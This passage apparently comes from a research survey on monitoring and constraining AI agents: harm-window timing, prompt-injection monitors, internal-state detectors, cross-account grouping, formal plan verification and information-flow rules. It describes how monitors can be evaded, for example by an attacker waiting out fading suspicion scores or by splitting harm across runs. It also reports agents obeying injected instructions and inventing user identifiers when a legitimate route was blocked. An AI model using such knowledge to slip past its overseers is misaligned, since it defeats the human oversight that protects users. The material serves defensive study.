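For each harmful run, they marked a harm window. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful, and closes at X, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If t is the position of the monitor's first flag, the flag is well timed when:

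E ≤ t ≤ X

The phishing run described earlier has 72 messages. The agent drafts the phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, logs in with a stolen password at message 51, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on the draft counts as early because an unsent draft does no harm. After message 68, a flag is late because nobody can recall the data. This window is unusually long, since the median in these runs is ten messages.

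Two common measures, AUC and recall, don't depend on when in a run the monitor becomes suspicious. Each monitor in the study gives messages suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and a run's overall score is the highest of these. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher overall score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Recall here is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags at any point, with the threshold set so that it flags at most 10% of harmless runs.

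The table gives the results for four monitors that all used Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole run so far | The intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole run so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
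| Quotations selected from the run | The agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and recall had the worst timing. Even at its best threshold, it raised its first flag inside the window in only about 17% of harmful runs. The monitor with the best timing, which selects suspicious quotations and then judges only those, did so in about 50%. With a different underlying model, Qwen3.6, the best monitor reached 54%.

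These figures somewhat overstate the monitors' performance because the researchers chose each threshold using the same runs on which they measured the timing. When they set the thresholds in advance using separate harmless runs, the best Gemma monitor's share of well-timed flags fell from 50% to 38%.

The monitor that saw one message at a time still caught 78% of harmful runs, while Hossain and colleagues' monitor without memory did poorly, probably because the cases were different. Many of the DecomposedHarm runs contain a step that is alarming by itself, such as a phishing email, whereas a monitor could recognise the harm in Hossain and colleagues' 80 cases only if it knew the earlier steps. A procedure made entirely of ordinary steps is more like Hossain and colleagues' cases. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs that Pramod and colleagues labelled, the model that marked the windows found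 no concretely harmful action. Those runs may include some of the closest matches to a harmful office procedure, but the timing results exclude them because there was no point at which to open the window.

### Why the flags came early

Almost all the mistimed flags came before the window. Among the monitors whose flags the researchers sorted by timing, none flagged more than 3% of harmful runs after the window when thresholds were fixed in advance.

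The researchers examined 21 of the early flags to find out what had triggered them. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, looking for a target's passwords or profiling a private person. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the window probably opened a little late. Only one was clearly a mistake. Many early flags are therefore not false alarms in the usual sense, since a security team might want to be warned about a draft phishing email.

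It is also uncertain where the window opens. A language model chose the opening message in each run, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 runs it also marked. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors the researchers compared. The monitor whose share was 17% was at a further disadvantage because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent responded. Its share rose to 41% when the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's own messages.

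Early flags would cause more trouble with the spreadsheet skill. The monitor has very little time to act there, because nothing harmful happens until the agent decides to upload the file. A monitor that flagged the agent for opening the spreadsheet would also interrupt every honest summary. It could safely intervene sooner if it had access to the skill's instructions and could use them to predict the upload. The DecomposedHarm runs do not test this, because the requests arrive one at a time.

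### Judging what the agent does

Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on prompt injection, in which the agent reads a malicious instruction in an email or other tool result. They used 947 combinations of a user's task and an injected task. In the harmful runs, the agent obeyed the injected instruction, and in the harmless runs, it ignored the instruction and finished the user's task.

The monitor that read the whole run and judged the intent of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52 here, barely better than guessing. When the researchers asked it to judge the agent's current action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985. On the split tasks, the same change had reduced the AUC by less than 0.01.

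Harmful and harmless runs both contain the malicious text, so a monitor that looks for suspicious content gives both a high score. The runs differ only in what the agent does next. A company might run into the same problem if its agent sorts reported phishing emails or reviews suspicious skills, because the agent would handle alarming text all day without doing anything wrong.

Monitors also flag many runs in which the agent refuses to do harm. The researchers copied the beginnings of harmful runs and ended each copy with the agent declining to continue. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm, the content-judging monitor still flagged between 82% and 99% of the runs with most underlying models. It often treated the refusal as evidence of harm, because an agent that explains that a task looks like fraud has to mention fraud. Monitors that judged actions almost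 never flagged the refusal, but with most models they had already flagged 28–48% of these runs during the preparation, far above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless runs.

### Accidents and alarming words

Premature alarms are also common when nobody intends harm. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 simulated runs in which an agent puts efficiency ahead of safety and drifts into dangerous behavior. The settings include kitchens, laboratories and office software. In one run, the system reports that some files are tagged as critical assets, and the agent later bypasses a confirmation and deletes them in bulk.

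The researchers marked the first sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. To succeed, a monitor had to interrupt at or after the first sign but before the irreversible turn, and name the specific type of risk. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 40.74%. It interrupted at the right time in 68% of runs, so timing was only part of its difficulty. On average, the 16 models interrupted too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

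Sun and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. In 115 runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro had interrupted too early, it now interrupted within the correct window. QwQ-32B, a smaller open model that had been premature about as often, made the same improvement in only 27 runs. The researchers conclude that the open models depend more on vocabulary. That is plausible, but the count doesn't show whether QwQ-32B kept interrupting too soon or stopped noticing the danger.

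In an office, a monitor that relied on vocabulary would interrupt legitimate accounting work and might miss a malicious upload. Agents that handle accounts encounter the word "transfer" constantly, and a malicious instructor can describe an upload as validation or backup.

### Signals inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and these internal states can hold information that never appears in its answer. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) looked for signs of danger in these states.

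Researchers compared pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed, and that difference made one run safe and the other unsafe. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe run the higher score. A simple measurement of the models' internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The guards' internal states contained information about the danger, but it had little effect on their verdicts.

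The researchers then built a detector called TACIT. A language model reads the record of a run, and TACIT takes the list of numbers x from one of its middle layers. In the simplest version, the probability that the run is unsafe is:

s = σ(u · x + c)

The weights u and the constant c come from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one of the models, this version has only 5,121 adjustable numbers.

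On six benchmarks, the simple version of TACIT averaged a macro-F1 score of 80.7 out of 100, and more elaborate versions reached 86.2. The best of the released guards scored 62.3. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. But TACIT had been trained on other examples from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of the training, the best version scored 65.7 and the best guard 61.1. With one of the two underlying models, the simple version scored lower than the guard. Much of TACIT's advantage came from training on similar cases, and it might largely disappear on an unfamiliar kind of procedure.

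TACIT still has practical advantages. It took 40 milliseconds to judge a run, compared with 215 for one of the guards. Unlike DART, which needs access to the agent's internal states, TACIT reads those of its own model, so it also works when the defender cannot access the agent's.

However, TACIT assesses complete runs, and by the end of a run the spreadsheet has already left the computer. TACIT is fast enough to check the record after every step, but the benchmark scores don't show how early it would detect harm or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

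### Harm spread over several runs

An agent's files, task lists and memories carry over from one run to the next, but *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that common safeguards start afresh with each run. Suppose an agent copies salary figures into a notes file on Monday and sends the notes to a supplier on Friday. A monitor that checks only Friday's run may not detect that the notes contain salary figures.

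The researchers proved that the limit described earlier, on what a monitor can distinguish within its view, also applies to a series of runs. Let V be everything a monitor sees over the whole series. If V follows the same probability distribution in the harmful series as in comparable harmless ones, then:

P(alarm | harmful) = P(alarm | harmless)

A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful series would therefore also raise a false alarm in 90% of the harmless ones. The defender has to give the monitor more evidence, such as the history of the notes file, because a more capable model would not help. However, even a monitor that forgets each run may find clues within a single run, and then the theorem does not apply.

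Small risks also add up over repeated runs, as they do over paths between skills. If failures were independent, a safeguard that fails in 5% of runs would probably fail at least once in 14 runs. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a safeguard that misses a harmful step in one run may well miss it every time. In that case, a harmful procedure that runs monthly and gets past the safeguard once would probably keep getting past it.

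An obvious remedy is to carry a suspicion score from run to run and let it fade. Let r be the risk found in the current run and γ a number below 1. The new score is:

new score = max(r, γ × old score)

With γ = 0.5, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one uneventful run and 0.2 after two. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can wait for the score to fade, and that the wait is the same whether the agent runs for a week or for years. In their own system, LoopHarness, the score stops fading once the agent breaks a definite rule, such as one against treating untrusted content as trusted policy. A high score based on a model's judgement still fades, so an ambiguous run doesn't count against the agent for the rest of the session.

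LoopHarness also restricts what the agent may do, so its results do not measure detection alone. In tests, attacks on what an agent carries between runs succeeded 0.1% of the time with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4–97.6% with other defences. The agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks when no attack was present.

### Harm spread over many accounts

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign described earlier hid its purpose by giving Claude many small tasks. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic later recognised the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The paper describes a monitor that makes such connections while the agents are still working.

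The monitor handles each new request in three stages:

- **Scoring.** An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
- **Grouping.** A separate model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing group of conversations. It assigns the conversation to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
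- **Escalation.** Another language model examines the request together with the most suspicious related conversations. This happens only if the request itself has a high score or its group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious conversations from other sessions.

Comparing a request with group centres is much quicker than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor, because few requests reach the final stage.

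Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated cyberattacks whose parts were spread over separate accounts, hidden in a stream of harmless conversations. The table compares it with an ordinary monitor that used the same language model:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
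| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations when set to catch as many attacks. The grouping monitor also cut the study's measure of time to detection by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

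The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even 100 to 1 is a high concentration of attacks for a service with millions of users, so the benefit in practice could be smaller. They also had six people with full knowledge of how the system worked attack it for two months, which led to improvements. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same attempt. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can hide some of the evidence.

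Malicious skills might be easier to group than these attacks. The attackers in the test disguised each part as a different piece of routine work, but a skill gives every user's agent the same text to follow. Conversations about the skill would probably fall into the same group, so a reviewer could see that files from many unrelated users were going to one address. The letssendit skill described earlier, which pooled money from many people's agents, might stand out in the same way.

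But similarity alone would not make the group suspicious, since thousands of people may run a legitimate payroll skill in the same way. The system examines a group only if some of its conversations already look somewhat suspicious. If every step of a skill looked ordinary, the scores might never be high enough for the system to examine the group. The study covered cyberattacks and did not test office procedures.

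### False alarms and the person who answers them

A 10% limit on false alarms is lenient for a benchmark and even more so for a workplace, where it would allow up to 100,000 interruptions per million harmless runs. If harmful runs are as rare as malicious skills are on hubs, nearly all the alarms would be false.

Pramod and colleagues tested three core monitors with Gemma on both split tasks and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations, no threshold could keep false alarms down to 2% and still flag anything, because too many harmless runs received the highest scores. The grouping monitor refused as few as 1.47% of harmless conversations, which is still 14,700 per million.

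A company can ask the user to decide instead of stopping the agent, but people often approve harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
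| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the user reads in the last prompt that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare the effect with the original instruction.

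Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Stating the effect did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either prompt. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request among thousands of safe ones will probably pay less attention.

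### Who gets to read the runs

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance. To check whether an agent is leaking a payroll file, a monitor has to read the file or at least have information about its contents. Reading the whole run exposes more than reading one step, because the record may include emails, customer details and documents unrelated to the suspicious action.

Some methods limit this exposure. An employer could run a small monitor on its own computers, so the records never leave the company. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, even a model with two billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks when given the whole run. It was less reliable on prompt injection, where judging the agent's actions gave an AUC of 0.81. Hossain and colleagues' monitor makes no calls to a language model and tracks where data came from, so it may need to keep less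 of the text.

Comparing accounts is more intrusive. The system designed by Brown and colleagues keeps suspicious conversations and shows them to another model when someone else makes a related request. If attacks are rare, most people whose conversations it keeps will be innocent. An employer can't easily make these comparisons alone, because the other victims of a malicious skill may work elsewhere. The company that runs the agent can compare accounts across employers, but its customers may not want it to keep their confidential work to do so.

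Deleting the records sooner would protect customers better but make slow schemes harder to detect. If a harmful payroll procedure runs once a month and the provider keeps suspicious conversations for a week, the monitor will never have records of two runs from the same company at once. It could still connect one company's run to runs at other companies that do payroll in the same week.

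## Can rules on the whole plan prevent the harm?

Rules can prevent harms that someone has described in advance. A system that checks every action against such rules can block a harmful upload even if nothing about it looks suspicious. One such system allowed no violations in tests on 207 tasks. But enforcement sometimes makes agents complete fewer tasks, the rules may be wrong, and a harmful procedure that breaks none of them will still run.

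### Judging a plan and enforcing a rule

Monitors that score suspicion estimate whether a run looks harmful, so they miss some harm and interrupt some honest work. A rule instead sets a condition that every action must meet. For the spreadsheet skill described earlier, which uploads the user's file for "validation", the rule might be:

- The user's file may not reach an address that the user has not approved.

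A program can enforce this by checking only what the agent is sending, where the data would go and what the user has approved. It doesn't have to determine whether the skill's author is honest or whether validation is a good reason to upload a file.

A rule on the whole plan helps only if someone has thought of it first. A model that judges whole plans might flag a harm that nobody had listed, such as the scheme that pooled money from many people's agents to buy a cryptocurrency token.

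### A second model that audits the plan

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies mostly on judgement but also enforces some limits. It works in four steps:

1. One model reads the user's chat history and extracts facts such as their job, health and emotional state.
2. Another model combines these facts with the current request and writes safety criteria, including forbidden actions, required precautions and limits on tools.
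3. The agent drafts a plan, and a plan monitor compares it with the criteria. The monitor can pass the plan, add limits to the tools or ask the agent for a new plan.
4. A "tool firewall" applies the limits to each tool call, and a further model checks the final answer.

The researchers tested the system on about 2,900 requests for which the right answer depends on the user. Advice to take an ordinary painkiller, for example, may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. When the system refused a request, it was right 93.9% of the time, but it caught only 61.6% of the requests it should have refused. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, caught 15.3%.

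Removing the plan monitor lowered the share of runs that a panel of language models rated safe from 91.2% to 78.0%. It also lowered the helpfulness score from 81.9% to 59.7%, so the monitor did not seem to make the agent less useful. However, a well-explained refusal with a safe alternative counts as helpful under that score, and Wu, Guo and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agent completed.

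The study did not test malicious procedures. Its method takes the user into account, which could still help against them, because the same upload may be harmless for one person and a serious leak for another. But the auditor is a language model that might accept "validation" as a reason, and its criteria also come from a model.

### A plan verified against formal rules

In November 2026, He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, described a system that checks plans against formal rules. One rule for an airline's agent is that it may cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger has not already flown. In symbols, every cancellation c needs a check c′ such that:

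- c′ ≺ c (the check comes first)
- booking(c′) = booking(c)
- result(c′) = "no flights flown"

The rule covers a sequence of actions, so nobody could enforce it by looking at the cancellation alone. Soteria applies such rules in four steps:

1. **Set-up.** A language model turns the company's written policy and tool descriptions into formal rules, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules per set.
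2. **Planning.** The agent writes its plan in a small formal language that states which tool to call, under what conditions, and what happens next. It can reuse ready-made plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
3. **Verification.** Dafny, an automated proof checker, tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules, gives each tool valid inputs and avoids getting stuck. If the plan fails, the agent receives a specific error message and can try again up to eight times. If no version passes completely, the agent continues with the best one.
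4. **Execution.** A monitor adds each proposed tool call to the record of the run and blocks the call if the result would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to continue.

In one example, an agent plans to look up a booking, confirm that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. Each step is reasonable, but the plan doesn't include checking whether the passenger has flown. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools.

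The researchers tested four models on airline, retail and computer tasks. The table shows the results for two of the models. The computer tasks, which involve files, documents and a command line, most resemble office procedures.

| Tasks | Model | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
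| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Computer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The agents completed more airline and retail tasks with Soteria than without it. On the computer tasks, both Claude models completed fewer with Soteria, but they obeyed the rules in more of the tasks they completed. GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number of computer tasks with or without Soteria, and Gemini 3 Flash completed slightly more with it.

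Soteria raised the cost of running Opus on airline tasks from 32 cents per task to about 80, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Computer tasks needed only one plan, and their cost fell from 97 cents per task to 43 with Soteria.

No run with Soteria broke a rule, but the researchers counted only violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The experiment therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover every harm.

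### Why blocking can leave tasks unfinished

An agent that meets a blocked action may give up or look for another unsafe way to do the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls the resulting loss the "verifier tax". In the study behind the term, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer requests, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented user identifiers when the system blocked the legitimate way to proceed.

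That study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Other results suggest the loss is avoidable. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria similarly gives the agent a plan to return to after a blocked action.

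### Agents often depart from their plans

Verifying the plan did not by itself make Soteria's agents obey the rules. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues tested the system with verified plans but without the monitor that checks each call. GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. With simple, unverified plans, the rates were 26% and 46%, so most of the protection came from checking the calls.

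A September 2026 study, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, helps to explain this. Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all the plan's checkable steps in order, even if it did other things in between.

The researchers say that agents followed the plan in only about 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though their detailed results show a rate of 12% for one combination of model and benchmark. On the fourth benchmark's web browsing tasks, the rate was 42–68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

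These figures are approximate. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed modestly with the automatic checker (scores of 0.31 and 0.34 out of 1) and with each other (0.35). Departing from a plan is also not harmful in itself, since an agent may have learned something new along the way.

Still, someone who approves a plan cannot assume the agent will follow it. Even a run that Oota and colleagues would count as faithful could include an extra upload between two approved steps.

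A stricter alternative is to have ordinary software give the agent one planned step at a time. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of completed tasks. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when software managed a plan divided into subgoals. It reached 92% with a method that tries several plans and picks the best result, though that method also had more attempts. Soteria has an optional mode that allows only planned steps, and He and colleagues suggest this mode for high-stakes work.

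### Rules about where data may go

A rule about data can apply whether or not the agent follows its plan. The 2025 design CaMeL combines such rules with protection against prompt injection. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the content that passes through those steps). Text in an email can then fill in a value but has only limited influence on the agent's actions.

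According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. When the agent uses a tool, CaMeL checks these labels against that tool's policy. A policy can restrict who receives confidential data or require that an input such as an account number come from a trusted source.

The separation of control flow from data flow would probably not help against the spreadsheet skill, because the upload is one of the skill's instructions. If the system trusts the skill, it will treat the upload as a legitimate step. A restriction on recipients would still apply. Let R(v) be the set of recipients whom the user has approved for data v. The agent may send v to a destination d only if:

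d ∈ R(v)

If the agent combines v1 and v2, the result may go only to recipients approved for both:

R(v) = R(v1) ∩ R(v2)

If the user has approved nobody else to receive the spreadsheet, the system will block the upload even if the skill calls it validation or backup. Copying the rows into a new file would not change this, because the copy keeps the restriction. Using one skill to read the file and another to send it would not change it either. A rule that the destination must come from the user would also stop the upload, because here the address comes from the skill's author.

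The rule would also block some useful work. The summary inherits the spreadsheet's restriction, so the agent could not email it to the user's manager without approval. Such systems therefore need exceptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two: declassification, which lets restricted data out under a stated policy, and endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, an employer might allow department totals to leave the company, but not individual salaries.

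It is also hard to tell which data influenced a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model reads its whole context as one stream of text, which may mix several sources. A cautious system may label every output with every restriction, until the labels no longer distinguish anything and the agent can hardly send any data. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source, but an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than a strict label.

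How much work such rules block depends partly on the design of the agent system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed multi-agent systems without running any language models. Some features of the connections between agents correlated very strongly with the loss of usefulness (up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and densely connected systems lost less usefulness.

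### When the address is approved for something else

Suppose the user's company sends its invoices to an outside accounting service, and the user has approved the service's address. A rule that checks only the address would allow a skill to upload the payroll there for "validation", even though the service has no right to that data.

A narrower approval would specify both the data and the recipient, so that invoices could go to the accounting service and payroll only to the pension provider. This would stop the upload if the system knew that the file contained payroll data. Someone would have to label the file or its folder, or the system would have to work out what the file contains, which it could get wrong.

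Specifying the purpose as well is harder. The pension provider needs salary figures to calculate contributions, but it might also use them to market financial products. The agent would send the same file to the same address in both cases. No rule about the agent's actions can distinguish the two, so the company has to rely on its contract with the provider.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that an enforcement system can prevent from those that it can only observe. The system can prevent an agent from uploading a file, but it often cannot even observe what the recipient does with the file afterwards. The decision to approve a recipient therefore has to take into account what they might do with it.

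Data rules also miss many kinds of harm. A procedure can delete records or always recommend the publisher's own products without sending a file anywhere.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, established a limit on what rules can achieve during execution. The result covers any monitor that watches the steps of a run and stops the run when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if:

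- the rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs
- a run that has broken the rule cannot put things right by what it does later
- every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, which roughly states that some bad thing never happens. "Nobody opens this file without permission" is a safety property. "Everyone who asks for the printer eventually gets it" is not, because however long someone has waited, the printer might still become free. It would become one if the rule set a time limit, such as ten minutes.

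A ban on information flow does not meet the first condition because, as McLean showed, a leak may be visible only when someone compares runs.

Schneider explains that monitors which claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that can be checked in a single run. One such rule is "no sending after reading a file", and a monitor needs only two states to enforce it:

| State | Reading a file | Sending data |
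|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allowed; move to the other state | Allowed |
| A file has been read | Allowed | Forbidden |

This would stop the spreadsheet skill's upload, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a meeting reminder after opening any file. A stricter rule can always replace a weaker one, but it may forbid harmless runs. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every such rule but is useless.

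The rule about approved recipients is a more practical compromise. It restricts only data derived from the spreadsheet, so the reminder could go out. But every exception makes the approximation less safe. For example, if the employer lets department totals leave the company, the total for a department with one employee reveals that person's salary.

Schneider's limit does not apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, because they can consider every path the program might take. Soteria checks plans this way. One of its rules for computer tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a write but cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria can reject a plan in advance if any successful path through it omits the read, and it checks again at the end of the task for anything left undone.

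### Estimating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

A monitor can use earlier runs to estimate what will happen later in the current one. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simplified description of the agent's situation. For a household robot, the description might record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and an expert decides which states are unsafe.

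The system then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. If runs left state i a total of n<sub>i</sub> times and went to state j on n<sub>ij</sub> of those occasions, it estimates the probability of that move as:

(n<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (n<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>)

Here k<sub>i</sub> is the number of possible moves from state i. The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero for a possible move that no past run made. ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. It can either stop the agent or warn it and let it reconsider.

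The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

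The strictest setting prevented almost all the harm, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. Warnings were a better compromise and preserved 80.4% of the original completion rate. Dantas and colleagues mistakenly give 80.4% as the completion rate itself, which makes the drop in completed tasks look much smaller than it was.

In tests on simulated cars, ProbGuard's false alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave 0.01 to 15.84 seconds of warning before a violation. At 0.5, it wrongly flagged 75% of safe runs, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them.

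ProbGuard would be difficult to use on a newly taught skill. The researchers built each model from 30 recorded runs, and a new skill has none. Runs of other skills may be a poor guide, because a skill is meant to change what the agent does.

The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the description of that state doesn't record that a report contains payroll rows, ProbGuard will give the same estimate for sending that report as for sending a harmless one. An expert could add this fact to the description, but would have to anticipate the problem, as someone writing a rule would.

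### Mistakes in writing the rules

Most users and employers will state their rules in ordinary language, and something has to translate them into a form that a program can check. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o converted descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

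A checker that applies a mistranslated rule can approve a harmful plan and give what the survey calls false assurance. The user sees no warning in the output, because the rule is valid and the plan satisfies it.

These error rates may not apply to current models or to security rules, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and describing an entire planning problem is harder than stating one restriction. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. For a different formal language, which expresses the order of events, accuracy ranged from 44.4% to 86.1% depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

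Human review helps but can miss mistakes, as shown by the corrections that He and colleagues had to make during their audit. They also checked, clause by clause, that every enforceable restriction on changing data in each policy had a matching formal rule. This check can reveal a rule that the translation left out, but not a harm that the company's policy never mentioned.

The person who supplies a procedure should not also supply the rules for it, since a malicious instructor could write rules that permit the upload. For the spreadsheet skill's rule, the user or employer has to decide whether a summary counts as "the user's file" and whether approving an address once approves it for every file.
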